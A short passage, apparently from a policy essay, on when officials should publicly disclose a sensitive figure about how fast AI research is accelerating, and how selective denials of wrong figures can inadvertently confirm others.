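Officials also have to decide in advance what would make them release the figure. A rumour on social media is a poor reason, because an official reply would confirm that there is something to discuss, but a newspaper report of the correct figure is a good reason. A report of the wrong figure is harder to handle. If a newspaper reports that AI research is running at ten times its old speed, a denial may prevent a panic. But if another newspaper reports double the speed a week later and the same officials decline to comment, readers will conclude that the second figure is right. Officials should therefore be ready to publish the real figure before they deny a wrong one.
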